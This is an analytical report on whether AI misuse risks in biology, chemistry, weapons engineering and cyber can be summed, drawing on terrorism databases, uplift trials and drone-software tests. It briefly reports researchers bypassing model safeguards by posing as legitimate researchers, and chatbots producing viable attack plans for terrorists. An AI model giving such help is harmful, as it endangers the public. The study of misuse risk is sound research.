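Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had scientists working on chemical weapons and anthrax, but al-Qaeda's deadliest attack used hijacked airliners and did not depend on that work succeeding. Other groups had already thought of using planes this way. Sandler describes hijackers in 1986 who intended to crash a jumbo jet into an Israeli city, and others in 1994 who planned to crash a plane in Paris.

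Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and the Islamic State used chemicals alongside their usual weapons in wartime. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of attacks and plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The database records a surge of attacks by the Iraqi branch in 2007 and another by the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 43 per cent of all the attacks in the database took place during an insurgency. An insurgent army can give chemical weapons to one unit while the others keep shooting and planting bombs, so a new method may add to such a group's attacks instead of replacing some of them.

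Small cells are different because the same few people have to do everything. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed by the Islamic State from Syria, first planned a chemical attack, then dropped it and tried to hide a bomb on an aeroplane. When that failed, the cell went back to chemicals, and the police stopped it. The year before, a couple in Britain planned to use the poison ricin, then switched to a bomb. A team of chemical experts and a team of explosives experts would each have counted both cells, although neither cell worked on more than one plot at a time.

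Binder has looked for this kind of switch throughout the database. In 12 of the 32 plots known to have been abandoned, or 37.5 per cent, the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. The true share could be higher, because some successful bombers may have considered poison first without anyone finding out. It could also be lower, because people who abandon a plot and return to ordinary life are unlikely to attract police or press attention.

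Binder mentions that unconventional plots fail so often that a government might sometimes do better to let plotters keep working with chemicals than to push them towards a bomb.

### How many attackers pursue more than one kind of weapon

The database also roughly shows how much the biology and chemistry lists overlap. It covers 593 ideologically motivated attacks and plots between 1990 and 2024. About 77 per cent involved a chemical agent and 22 per cent a biological one. In 51 cases the plotters explored both.

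Those 51 cases make up 11 per cent of the chemical cases and 39 per cent of the biological ones. Someone who considers a biological weapon is therefore much more likely to have considered a chemical one than the other way round. The same imbalance exists between bombers and people who would start an epidemic. As a result, the biology team's list has the larger share of people whom another team has also counted.

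The overlap is even larger in a companion database of 541 named individuals, of whom 416 pursued or used chemical agents and 245 biological agents. Those two counts add up to 661, so at least 120 people appear in both groups. That is about half of the biological group and 29 per cent of the chemical group.

The database counts each member of an organisation separately, so a single group can inflate such a figure. Aum, for example, pursued both kinds of weapon. But the database includes only 46 cult members. Even if all 46 had pursued both kinds, removing them would leave at least 74 people in the overlap, or 37 per cent of the remaining people who pursued biological agents.

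Criminals with private motives seem to specialise more. A third Maryland database, still a prototype, has 71 criminal cases, nearly all committed by individuals. The offenders explored more than one kind of agent in only three of them. Someone who wants to poison a relative or punish an employer needs only one method that works.

None of these figures measures how many people who want to spread a contagious disease would accept another weapon instead, which is the overlap that matters most for expected deaths. About half of the biological cases in the ideological database involved toxins, which are poisons that do not spread from person to person. A plotter who considers both ricin and cyanide is choosing between two similar weapons. The database contains too few people who wanted a contagious disease to estimate how many would have switched. It also relies on public sources, so it omits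 anyone who considered several weapons and told nobody.

### Why most attackers choose guns and bombs

Unconventional attacks have killed far fewer people than experts once feared. After Aum's attacks, prominent politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). The Maryland researchers counted 546 deaths from the effects of unconventional weapons in ideological attacks between 1990 and 2024. That is an undercount, because some attacks have unknown death tolls, but it is less than a fifth of the number who died on September 11.

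Cost is part of the explanation. Sandler notes that the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost about $400 to make, did $550 million of damage, and could have killed more people than the 2001 attack if the bombers had parked it slightly differently. A group with a method that cheap has little reason to spend years on a laboratory. Lack of skill is another part. Binder finds that the people in the database generally had little training or experience in chemistry or biology, and that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access. The database has no attacks since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin.

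Some attackers who used guns and bombs would have preferred deadlier weapons. Bleek mentions Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and firearms. His manifesto recommended biological weapons, especially anthrax, but no evidence has emerged that he had any ability to make them. The manifesto suggests that he used conventional weapons at least partly because he could not make biological ones, so an analyst who looked only at his attacks could misjudge which weapons he preferred.

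Why attackers use guns and bombs matters to a company about to release a general assistant. If they use them only because everything else is too hard, an assistant that makes biological attacks easier could attract many of them to biology, but it will attract few if they prefer guns and bombs. It is hard to tell from past attacks which explanation is right, because they would look much the same in both cases.

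Surprisingly little research could separate the two explanations. Binder recommends studying how terrorists choose their weapons, particularly why some prefer unconventional ones. *Pick Your POICN*, which introduced an earlier version of the database, says that most work on the subject is either theory or detailed accounts of a few famous cases. The Maryland researchers did not interview any offenders, although some are in prison and might be willing to explain what they considered and rejected.

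### What switching does to the sum

The share of attackers who would switch methods gives an estimate of how far off the board's total is. In the earlier model of attackers' choice, the ratio of the true total to the sum of the separate figures was 1 ÷ (1 + (D − 1)p), where D is the number of domains and p is the share of the pool that each method would attract by itself. In that model, p is also the share of the other methods' users who would switch to a method if it were the only one left, so the switching rate can be used for p.

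| Share who would switch | Ratio with two domains | Ratio with four domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 37.5% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The risks from different domains add up if no attackers switch methods, but share one total if all of them do. The studies of ordinary crime point to the upper rows of the table, and the hijacking estimates point to the bottom row. If attackers switched at the rate Binder found among abandoned plots, adding up the four reports would give about twice the true number of attacks. That rate comes from 32 plots and describes a move from unconventional weapons to conventional ones, so it is only a rough guide to other switches.

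A single rate for all four domains is also unrealistic. Enders expects terrorists to turn to attacks that resemble the one they have lost, as the hijackers seem to have done when they took hostages elsewhere. Chemical agents and toxins are close substitutes, but an extortionist who can no longer break into computers will not turn to biological weapons. The company can therefore probably add the cyber figure to the others with little error, while the figures for biology, chemistry and explosives need a large discount.

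The table counts attacks, not deaths. If attackers who switch from biology use a weapon that kills a hundredth as many people, their attacks cause few deaths compared with the number that blocking biology would prevent, so the sum of expected deaths across domains stays nearly correct.

### From harder to easier

Metal detectors, embassy walls and police patrols all made attacks harder, whereas an assistant makes them easier. In principle, the same evidence could apply to both cases. If people choose only by comparing the options available at the time, then someone who switched from hijacking to kidnapping when airports installed metal detectors would switch back if airports removed them.

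Real attackers, however, have habits and have invested in particular methods. A detector forces a hijacker to change his plans, but a bomber does not have to switch when pathogens become easier to make. He may have spent years learning about explosives and see no reason to start again. Existing attackers may therefore be less ready to take up an easier method than to abandon one that has become harder, at least at first. Any delay could be short because, as Sandler points out, news reports let terrorists copy each other's innovations quickly.

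A more serious problem is that studies of hardening observe only people who were already attacking. They can show how many of them switched or stopped, but not how many peaceful people would have started if the method had been easier. The hijacking wave gives some evidence that an easier method draws in new attackers. Hijackings were rare from 1961 to 1965, when the authorities caught 80 per cent of American hijackers, and peaked between 1968 and 1972, after the chance of capture had fallen sharply. Other terrorism did not shrink as hijackings increased, since international attacks of all kinds rose from 125 in 1968 to 558 in 1972.

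It is hard to tell what caused the wave. Hijackers may have been imitating one another, and Sandler traces the growth of international terrorism to the aftermath of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Still, the wave fits Righetti's assumption that more people attempt an attack when it looks easier, and nothing about it suggests that most of the newcomers were already terrorists who had switched methods.

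A general assistant also differs from a metal detector because it affects many methods at once. Detectors made hijacking harder than kidnapping, which gave terrorists a reason to switch to kidnapping. If an assistant made every method easier by the same proportion, their relative difficulty would not change, so existing attackers would have no new reason to prefer one method to another, but they could carry out more attacks. Sandler argues that policies that reduce terrorists' resources are especially effective because they should reduce attacks of every kind. An assistant that helps with every method works like an increase in resources, so by the same reasoning it should increase attacks of every kind.

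Even then, it would not be safe to add the four separate figures, because each includes people who would switch from the other three methods. If help were available for all four methods, many of those people would not switch.

The evidence on substitution is still a reason to discount the sum of risks across domains when a method becomes easier rather than harder, but it is little help in estimating how many new attackers there will be. It may also be misleading about severity. Most known plotters who switched away from unconventional weapons, such as those in Binder's abandoned plots, turned to bombs because they could not carry out their original plans. An assistant that could help them past the difficulty might keep some from switching and lead others who had already switched to return to unconventional weapons. The number of attacks might then change very little while the expected number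 of deaths rose sharply.

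## Bottlenecks that every kind of attack shares

Several of the plots in the previous section failed for reasons that had little to do with the weapon. Police action, or the fear of it, put an end to the Sydney cell's plot and to Aum Shinrikyo's first laboratories. A group building a bomb would have run the same risk. If all attacks share some steps, a model that makes those steps easier raises the danger in all four domains at once, while one that provides only scientific knowledge, however extensive, may change little in any of them.

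### Which steps stop which attacks

A mass-casualty attack usually requires a workable plan, money, secrecy, enough people, persistence, hands-on skill, materials and a way to deliver the weapon. The table contains rough judgements of how these requirements affect small groups without state backing.

| Domain | Where most small groups would fail | What is less of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Hands-on skill, persistence, planning a project with many stages | Money and, increasingly, materials |
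| Chemical | Getting materials and making enough without attracting attention; delivery | Hands-on skill, for a trained chemist |
| Engineering: simple bombs | Secrecy, especially when buying materials | Money, recruiting |
| Engineering: drones and missiles | Skilled labour, materials, manufacturing | Delivery, once the weapon works |
| Cyber | Expertise; turning a break-in into physical harm | Materials, manual skill, transport |

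Cyberattacks lack most of the physical steps that other attacks require. CSIS thinks AI has advanced faster in cyber than in other domains partly for this reason, and partly because skills that a computer can check, such as coding, are the easiest to train. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend so heavily on materials that Anthropic left them out of its February 2026 risk assessment.

Steps with the same name can be different obstacles in different domains. For a hacker, secrecy means hiding where an intrusion came from, while for a bomb-maker it means buying supplies without alarming the seller, so advice about one is of little use for the other. The need for persistence is more similar across domains, since the tendency to give up that Righetti estimated for biological plots would probably hinder any project that takes a year.

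### The chain model

In the simplest model of an attack, the attacker completes the shared steps with probability s, and then the steps specific to the weapon with probability d.

chance of success = s × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises s from 0.25 to 0.5 and d from 0.1 to 0.3.

| What the model helps with | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | |
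| Shared steps only | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Weapon-specific steps only | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.125 |

The separate gains add up to 0.075, but the gain from both kinds of help together is 0.125. The extra 0.05 is the product of the two improvements, 0.25 and 0.2, and represents attempts that succeed only with help at both stages.

When a general assistant helps with the different skills that one attack needs, the effects therefore multiply, because the attacker needs all of them. Helping with more than one weapon adds less, because the weapons are substitutes and the attacker needs only one.

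The company's biology team will measure the full gain of 0.125 if it studies the whole attack. If it tests only laboratory work and assumes the rest of the plot is as hard as before, it will report a gain of only 0.05. The other teams could make the same mistake, and none would notice, because no team is responsible for testing whether the assistant helps with planning or perseverance.

This error makes the sum of the four reports too low, while substitution makes it too high. The earlier model of how attackers choose a method, with its pool of 1,000 people, shows how the two errors combine. Suppose each team correctly predicts how many people its method would attract by itself, but assumes a success rate of 7.5 per cent when the real rate is 15 per cent.

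| Share of the pool that each method attracts alone | Attempts, summed over four reports | Successes, summed over four reports | Actual attempts | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 2,010 | 151 | 802 | 120 |
| 1% | 40 | 3 | 39 | 6 |

The board would overestimate the number of successful attacks by a quarter in the first row and miss half of them in the second. The second row may be closer to reality if few people respond to any single method, so the board can't assume that adding the reports together is cautious.

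A shared step that the assistant does not make easier limits the success rate in every domain. If s stays at 0.25, even perfect help with every weapon cannot raise the success rate of an attempt above 25 per cent. Repeated attempts may not get around this limit. Suppose d is 0.3 and someone tries all four weapons in turn. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success is about 27 per cent. But if three people in four can't keep any plot secret, they will fail every time, and the average chance falls to 19 per cent.

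Multiplying s by d is correct only if d is measured among people who have already got through the shared steps. Those people may be better than average at everything. Suppose half of all attackers have s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, and the other half have no chance at either stage. The averages, 0.25 and 0.1, multiply to 2.5 per cent, but the true success rate is 5 per cent. An experiment on volunteers who have never had to keep a plot secret or find their own money could miss this difference.

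### Planning

AI companies have tested whether their models help people plan an attack mostly for biological weapons. In Anthropic's trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Anthropic gives the ratio as 2.53, compared with 1.70 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

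Every participant's plan still contained critical failures, though Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people who used the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group. It also notes that such trials leave out hands-on knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

The ratio of 2.53 does not measure an increase in the chance of a successful attack, because a grader adds up marks for the different parts of a plan, whereas an attack fails if any essential part fails. A ten-step plan with nine perfect steps and one impossible one could score 90 per cent and have no chance of working. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have a 35 per cent chance. A large rise in scores might therefore leave the danger unchanged, while a later, smaller rise might increase it sharply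 if it came from fixing the last critical failure.

Earlier trials found less benefit. Chan and colleagues report that neither an OpenAI test with 100 participants nor an exercise by the research organisation RAND found a significant benefit over the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and Claude 3, which also found no significant benefit. The trials differed in design, but better models probably account for much of the change. Anthropic did not repeat the Opus 4 trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, so the 2.53 figure describes a model well behind the present ones.

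The board also can't tell from the planning trial how much of the improvement would carry over to other kinds of attack. Some of the extra marks may come from better knowledge of biology, and some from a better sense of how to organise a long project. To separate the two, testers would have to grade the same people's plans for different weapons.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest experiment on hands-on work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The participants worked alone on five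 tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

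Three successive gains of 1.42 would multiply to almost 2.9, but the same statistical model gave only 1.32 for the core sequence. AI was most useful for growing cells, which most people managed anyway, and much less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. This may explain the smaller gain. If an AI model speeds up only the easy steps, attackers reach the bottleneck sooner but get no help passing it.

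Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs Righetti, who helped lead the trial, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

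Results differ sharply for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that required no laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they beat the experts, who had used only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. In a UK AI Security Institute study described by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus.

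A gap this wide suggests that physical work, not information, stops novices, but a reanalysis of the laboratory trial complicates that conclusion. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They looked closely at one part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill, deciding which pieces of DNA to join and by what method.

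In the AI group, 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41 per cent. The original analysis's count gives a lower rate, about 21 per cent, because it included all 56 people who had requested the right pieces. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones.

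The chain model gives a rough estimate of how better advice might have changed the result. Sixty people got far enough to request materials. If correct advice had brought all of them to the bench with the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent had succeeded there, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 may have been more careful than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

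A large effect in the laboratory need not raise overall risk by as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

In the chain model, help that makes one stage five times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed, but only for people who need the help. In Righetti's estimates, about three-quarters of the people now capable of causing an epidemic have doctorates in biology. If the other quarter became five times as numerous and the biologists gained nothing, the total would double (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). The forecasters' answer is consistent with novices now being a small part of the danger, though they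 may have had other reasons for it, such as outbreaks that begin with laboratory accidents.

### The dispute over hands-on knowledge

Specialists disagree about how far a novice could get with good instructions. The dispute is about tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs, and that they keep mistaking information for skill. A factory in Kazakhstan needed five years to produce a Soviet anthrax weapon after receiving the protocol from a Russian institute. Scientists who had designed the weapon had to work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to local equipment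 and conditions took three more years.

In her account, some of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams and disappears when they break up, so no individual can have all of it. Each later stage also requires different expertise, and a failure at one stage can ruin the work done at another. Covert groups learn especially slowly because the measures that hide them from the police also keep their members from learning from one another. A group's chances of staying hidden and of acquiring the necessary skills are therefore not independent, and improving one may worsen the other.

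Interviews with practising biologists support part of this. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes scientists who judge by feel how gently to handle a sample and notice contamination before any instrument detects it. A novice may not understand why an experiment failed, and so may not know what to ask a chatbot. Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists, yet its anthrax programme went wrong at several stages.

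SecureBio's scientists think this barrier is much weaker than it sounds. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty:

| Skill | Time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
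| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the last of these is a real barrier for novices, but believe the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. Many people have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

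The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to require a mentor. Yet about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though Hong and colleagues had made the work easier than a real project. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the results into a single process. Two smaller trials do little to settle the matter. Anthropic's pilot in 2024 had 8 participants, who all did surprisingly well at basic tasks with or without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, had 10 participants, too few to draw a conclusion.

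The disagreement is partly about the attacker's goal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet examples involve factories producing weapons for a state, while Jia and colleagues consider the easiest way for someone to do serious harm. A lone attacker could manage with less than the Soviet programme needed, so its history probably overstates the difficulty. But a large number of biology graduates doesn't show that many could complete a whole project alone and in secret, including the parts no course teaches.

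It also matters to the board whether the missing knowledge is specific to biology. If the main obstacle is a particular laboratory technique, an assistant that teaches it raises only the biological risk. But if the main obstacle is managing a long, secret project with many parts, it also hinders people trying to build chemical weapons or missiles. An assistant that made such projects manageable would then raise several risks that the company's teams had assessed separately.

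### Materials

A chatbot cannot supply materials, but it can help people look for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models can give detailed instructions for both obtaining and constructing pathogens and toxins. Developers have improved their safeguards, but researchers have bypassed them, for example by claiming to be doing legitimate research.

The physical obstacles in biology are also shrinking for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic cited cheaper synthetic DNA, standardised kits and easily available laboratory equipment. These changes make AI's help more valuable. In the chain model, the gain from better knowledge is the improvement in knowledge multiplied by the chance of getting through every other step, so the same advice helps someone twice as much if they are twice as likely to obtain the materials.

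Controls on materials make whatever the model can teach less useful. DNA suppliers, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences, though these checks protect only one domain, biology. The United States published a framework for such checks in 2023, but CSIS reports that the government has not finished an update due in August 2025.

### Conventional weapons

Until recently, developers published far less about conventional weapons than about biology. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tests models on finding people from fragments of information and on writing software that guides drones, both of which usually require scarce experts.

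In the main drone test, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The model had twelve launches per trial and could revise its code after each. The table shows how often the drone hit its target using software written by two of Anthropic's models and by Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

| Target | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
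| Parked, in conspicuous colours | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Drab colours | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |

None of the models could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. The tests also took place entirely in simulation, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing can substitute for testing real hardware. It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

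These results matter most for groups that already have the hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better guidance software raises the chance of passing the engineering stage by 20 percentage points. A group with a 90 per cent chance of passing the other stages then gains 18 points in its overall chance of success, while a novice with a 5 per cent chance gains 1. The Yemeni missile-builders Anthropic caught using Claude were much closer to the first case. Tests of engineering help would therefore miss most of this danger if they included only novices. In biology, testing only experts would leave out the people AI helps most.

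### Whether AI agents loosen the limit on labour

Attacks in every domain draw on the same limited supply of labour. A lone attacker has only so many hours, and a small cell can't openly advertise for specialists. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do some of the work.

AI models have gone furthest in hacking. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Finding targets is also getting cheaper. Anthropic argues that the high cost of surveillance protects many people more than secrecy does, since plenty of information about them is already for sale or freely available. In one of its tests, a model analysed a collection of simulated social media posts in about 11 minutes. A human analyst would have needed about two and a half hours just to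 read them.

Agents can now do part of the work in biology too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, finds that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA. But few attackers own such a robot, and Olvera notes that specialists have to calibrate automated laboratories for each new workflow. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make this expertise easier to transfer.

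How much an agent helps attackers persist therefore depends on how much of a project is desk work, so the same agent would help greatly in one domain and barely in another. Suppose two projects each take a year. The first needs three months of desk work and nine of physical work, and the second needs nine months of desk work and three of physical work. If agents did all the desk work almost instantly, the first project would still take nine months and the second only three. On Righetti's estimate that about 1/t of attackers are still working after t months, the share who finished would rise from 8 to 11 per cent for the first project and from 8 to 33 per cent for the second.

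Cheaper labour could also weaken substitution. Unlike the small cells in Sydney and Britain, someone whose agents handled most of the work could pursue two attacks at once, so the risks from those attacks would add up instead of replacing each other. This is most plausible for cyberattacks, because one person can still do only so much laboratory work by hand.

Attackers would also have less need to recruit. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, so a chemist who once needed an engineer's help might try to do without it. Fewer accomplices would mean fewer people who could talk to the police. But the attacker would reveal the plan to an AI company that may be watching for misuse, unless they ran a downloadable model such as Kimi K3 on their own computers. In Anthropic's tests, such a model was far behind the best models on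 drone tasks but close to them at locating people from their posts.

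## Ways the total could exceed the sum

Shared attackers make the company's sum too high, but help with several steps of one attack can make it too low. There are other reasons to think a broad assistant is more dangerous than a shared pool of attackers would suggest, but some only bring the total back towards the sum of the four figures. The total can exceed the sum only if help in one domain makes help in another more damaging.

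### Trying again with another weapon

So far, a man on four lists has usually made only one attack. Suppose instead that he tries the four domains in turn until an attack succeeds, with an invented 10 per cent chance of success in each. His chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, close to the sum of 40 per cent. If he kept attacking after a success, he would average 0.4 successful attacks, exactly the sum.

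This works only if he keeps starting again. The table shows what happens if some attackers give up after each failure.

| Share who try the next weapon after a failure | Chance of success | Ratio to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 0.86 |
| Half | 17% | 0.44 |
| A quarter | 13% | 0.32 |
| None | 10% | 0.25 |

Righetti estimates that few people persist for long, but the same estimates imply that those who finish one long attempt are unusually stubborn. If an attempt takes six months, then of those who finish one, half would last long enough to finish two, a third to finish three and a quarter to finish four. Their chance of success would be 19 per cent, about half the sum. Even that is too high, since a failed attack often ends in arrest or death.

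Organisations can survive failures that would stop an individual. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaret and Clarke describe terrorists as still experimenting with new technologies 25 years after September 11. In Nigeria, the researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and a rival faction. One story from that research, retold by dexteringram in *the handler was the app*, is about fighters who kept dying at the trenches around military bases. A commander described the problem to a chatbot, and the group adapted its motorcycles, practised, and then captured a base.

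Those fighters kept the same weapon and succeeded by fixing what had gone wrong, which exposes a weakness in the argument from repeated attempts. If every attempt is independent, four tries with one weapon also give a 34 per cent chance of success. An assistant that helped only with biology would then be as dangerous as one that helped with everything, and adding the four figures would overstate the risk as badly as before. Switching weapons improves an attacker's chances more than trying again only if the attacker keeps failing for a reason specific to the first weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did with biology.

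Repeated attempts therefore bring the total back towards the sum but normally can't take it further. They can if the attacker learns something from one failure that helps with a different weapon, such as how to buy supplies discreetly. If his chance rose from 10 per cent to 15, 20 and then 25 per cent over four attempts, he would succeed 54 per cent of the time. But a failure can also alert the police, which would lower his chances with every weapon.

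### Finding the weapon that suits

A broad assistant also lets attackers choose the method that fits their skills. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four attackers are each suited to a different weapon, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success with that weapon and a 2 per cent chance with any other. If the assistant helps with only one weapon, all four attackers use it, and the expected number of successes is 0.16. The four teams' reports therefore add up to 0.64. If the assistant helps with all four weapons, each attacker picks the one that suits them, and the expected number is 0.4.

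The ratio of the total to the sum is 0.63. It would have been 0.25 if the attackers had been equally good with all four weapons, and 1 if each had been useless with all but one, since they would have had nothing to switch to. It can't exceed 1, because a person who makes one attempt can't do better than his best option, and the best of four chances is never larger than their sum.

Attackers seem to choose methods they can carry out. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. For most people, only conventional weapons fit that description.

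Chatbots can already plan attacks using a range of methods. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI laboratories give conventional threats about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The matching argument supports this recommendation when risk is measured by the number of attacks, but less so when it is measured by expected deaths, because an attacker who finds a better match may choose a less deadly weapon.

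The limit on matching assumes that the same people will attempt attacks no matter what the assistant offers. Someone who thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of being able to get any one weapon may never ask about one. With four weapons, the chance that he could get at least one is 19 per cent (if they are independent), which might be enough to make him start. He would then be missing from all four separate estimates but counted in the total. Nobody has shown that would-be attackers reason this way, although it is a natural extension of Righetti's assumption that more people try when success seems more likely.

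### Imitation and recruitment

News of a successful attack may also inspire new attackers. *Contagion in mass killings and school shootings* (2015) tested this on American data by comparing two statistical models, one in which each incident temporarily makes others more likely and one in which incidents don't affect each other. The contagion model fitted significantly better. The increase in risk lasted 13 days on average. Each mass killing led to at least 0.30 new ones, and each school shooting to at least 0.22.

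The researchers suspected that national news coverage spreads the idea, much as one suicide in a school can lead to others. In ASU News' *Researchers find mass killings, school shootings are contagious*, one of them, Towers, acknowledges that they can never determine which shootings an earlier one inspired. Some of the inspired shootings might have happened anyway, only later.

If each attack inspires an average of 0.30 more, and those inspire others at the same rate, 100 original attacks become about 143. Imitation multiplies the increase in attacks by the same factor whether the assistant helps with one weapon or with four, so on its own it doesn't change the ratio of the joint increase to the sum of the separate ones.

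Imitation can make the total exceed the sum if attacks in one domain inspire attacks in another. Suppose that help in each of two domains leads to 10 original attacks, and that every attack, including imitations, inspires an average of 0.2 people who want to copy the weapon and 0.1 who prefer the other weapon. If the assistant helps with only one domain, only the first group can act, so the 10 attacks become 12.5. Adding the separate figures for the two domains gives 25. If the assistant helps with both, everyone inspired can act and the 20 original attacks become 28.6, about 14 per cent more than the sum.

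That example probably exaggerates the effect for the deadliest weapons. Mass shooters use guns, which are easy to get in much of the United States, and the study found more mass killings with firearms in states where more people own them. An impulse that fades in 13 days lasts long enough for a shooting but not for months of laboratory work. One case suggests that an attack with one weapon may influence an attack with another. The anthrax letters of 2001 came just weeks after the attacks of September 11, according to a history from the Combating Terrorism Center. The timing doesn't prove that the attacks led to the letters, and the FBI's suspect was an anthrax researcher who would have had little need for a chatbot's help.

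AI could also enlarge the pool directly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses of AI for terrorists, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Fear of AI may also be a motive. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines this possibility by looking at how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Most recruits to any cause will not want mass casualties. But if the pool grew by a fifth and all four teams had assumed its old size, the number of attacks in each domain would be a fifth higher than reported. The sum of their estimates could therefore be too low even if the domains did not reinforce each other.

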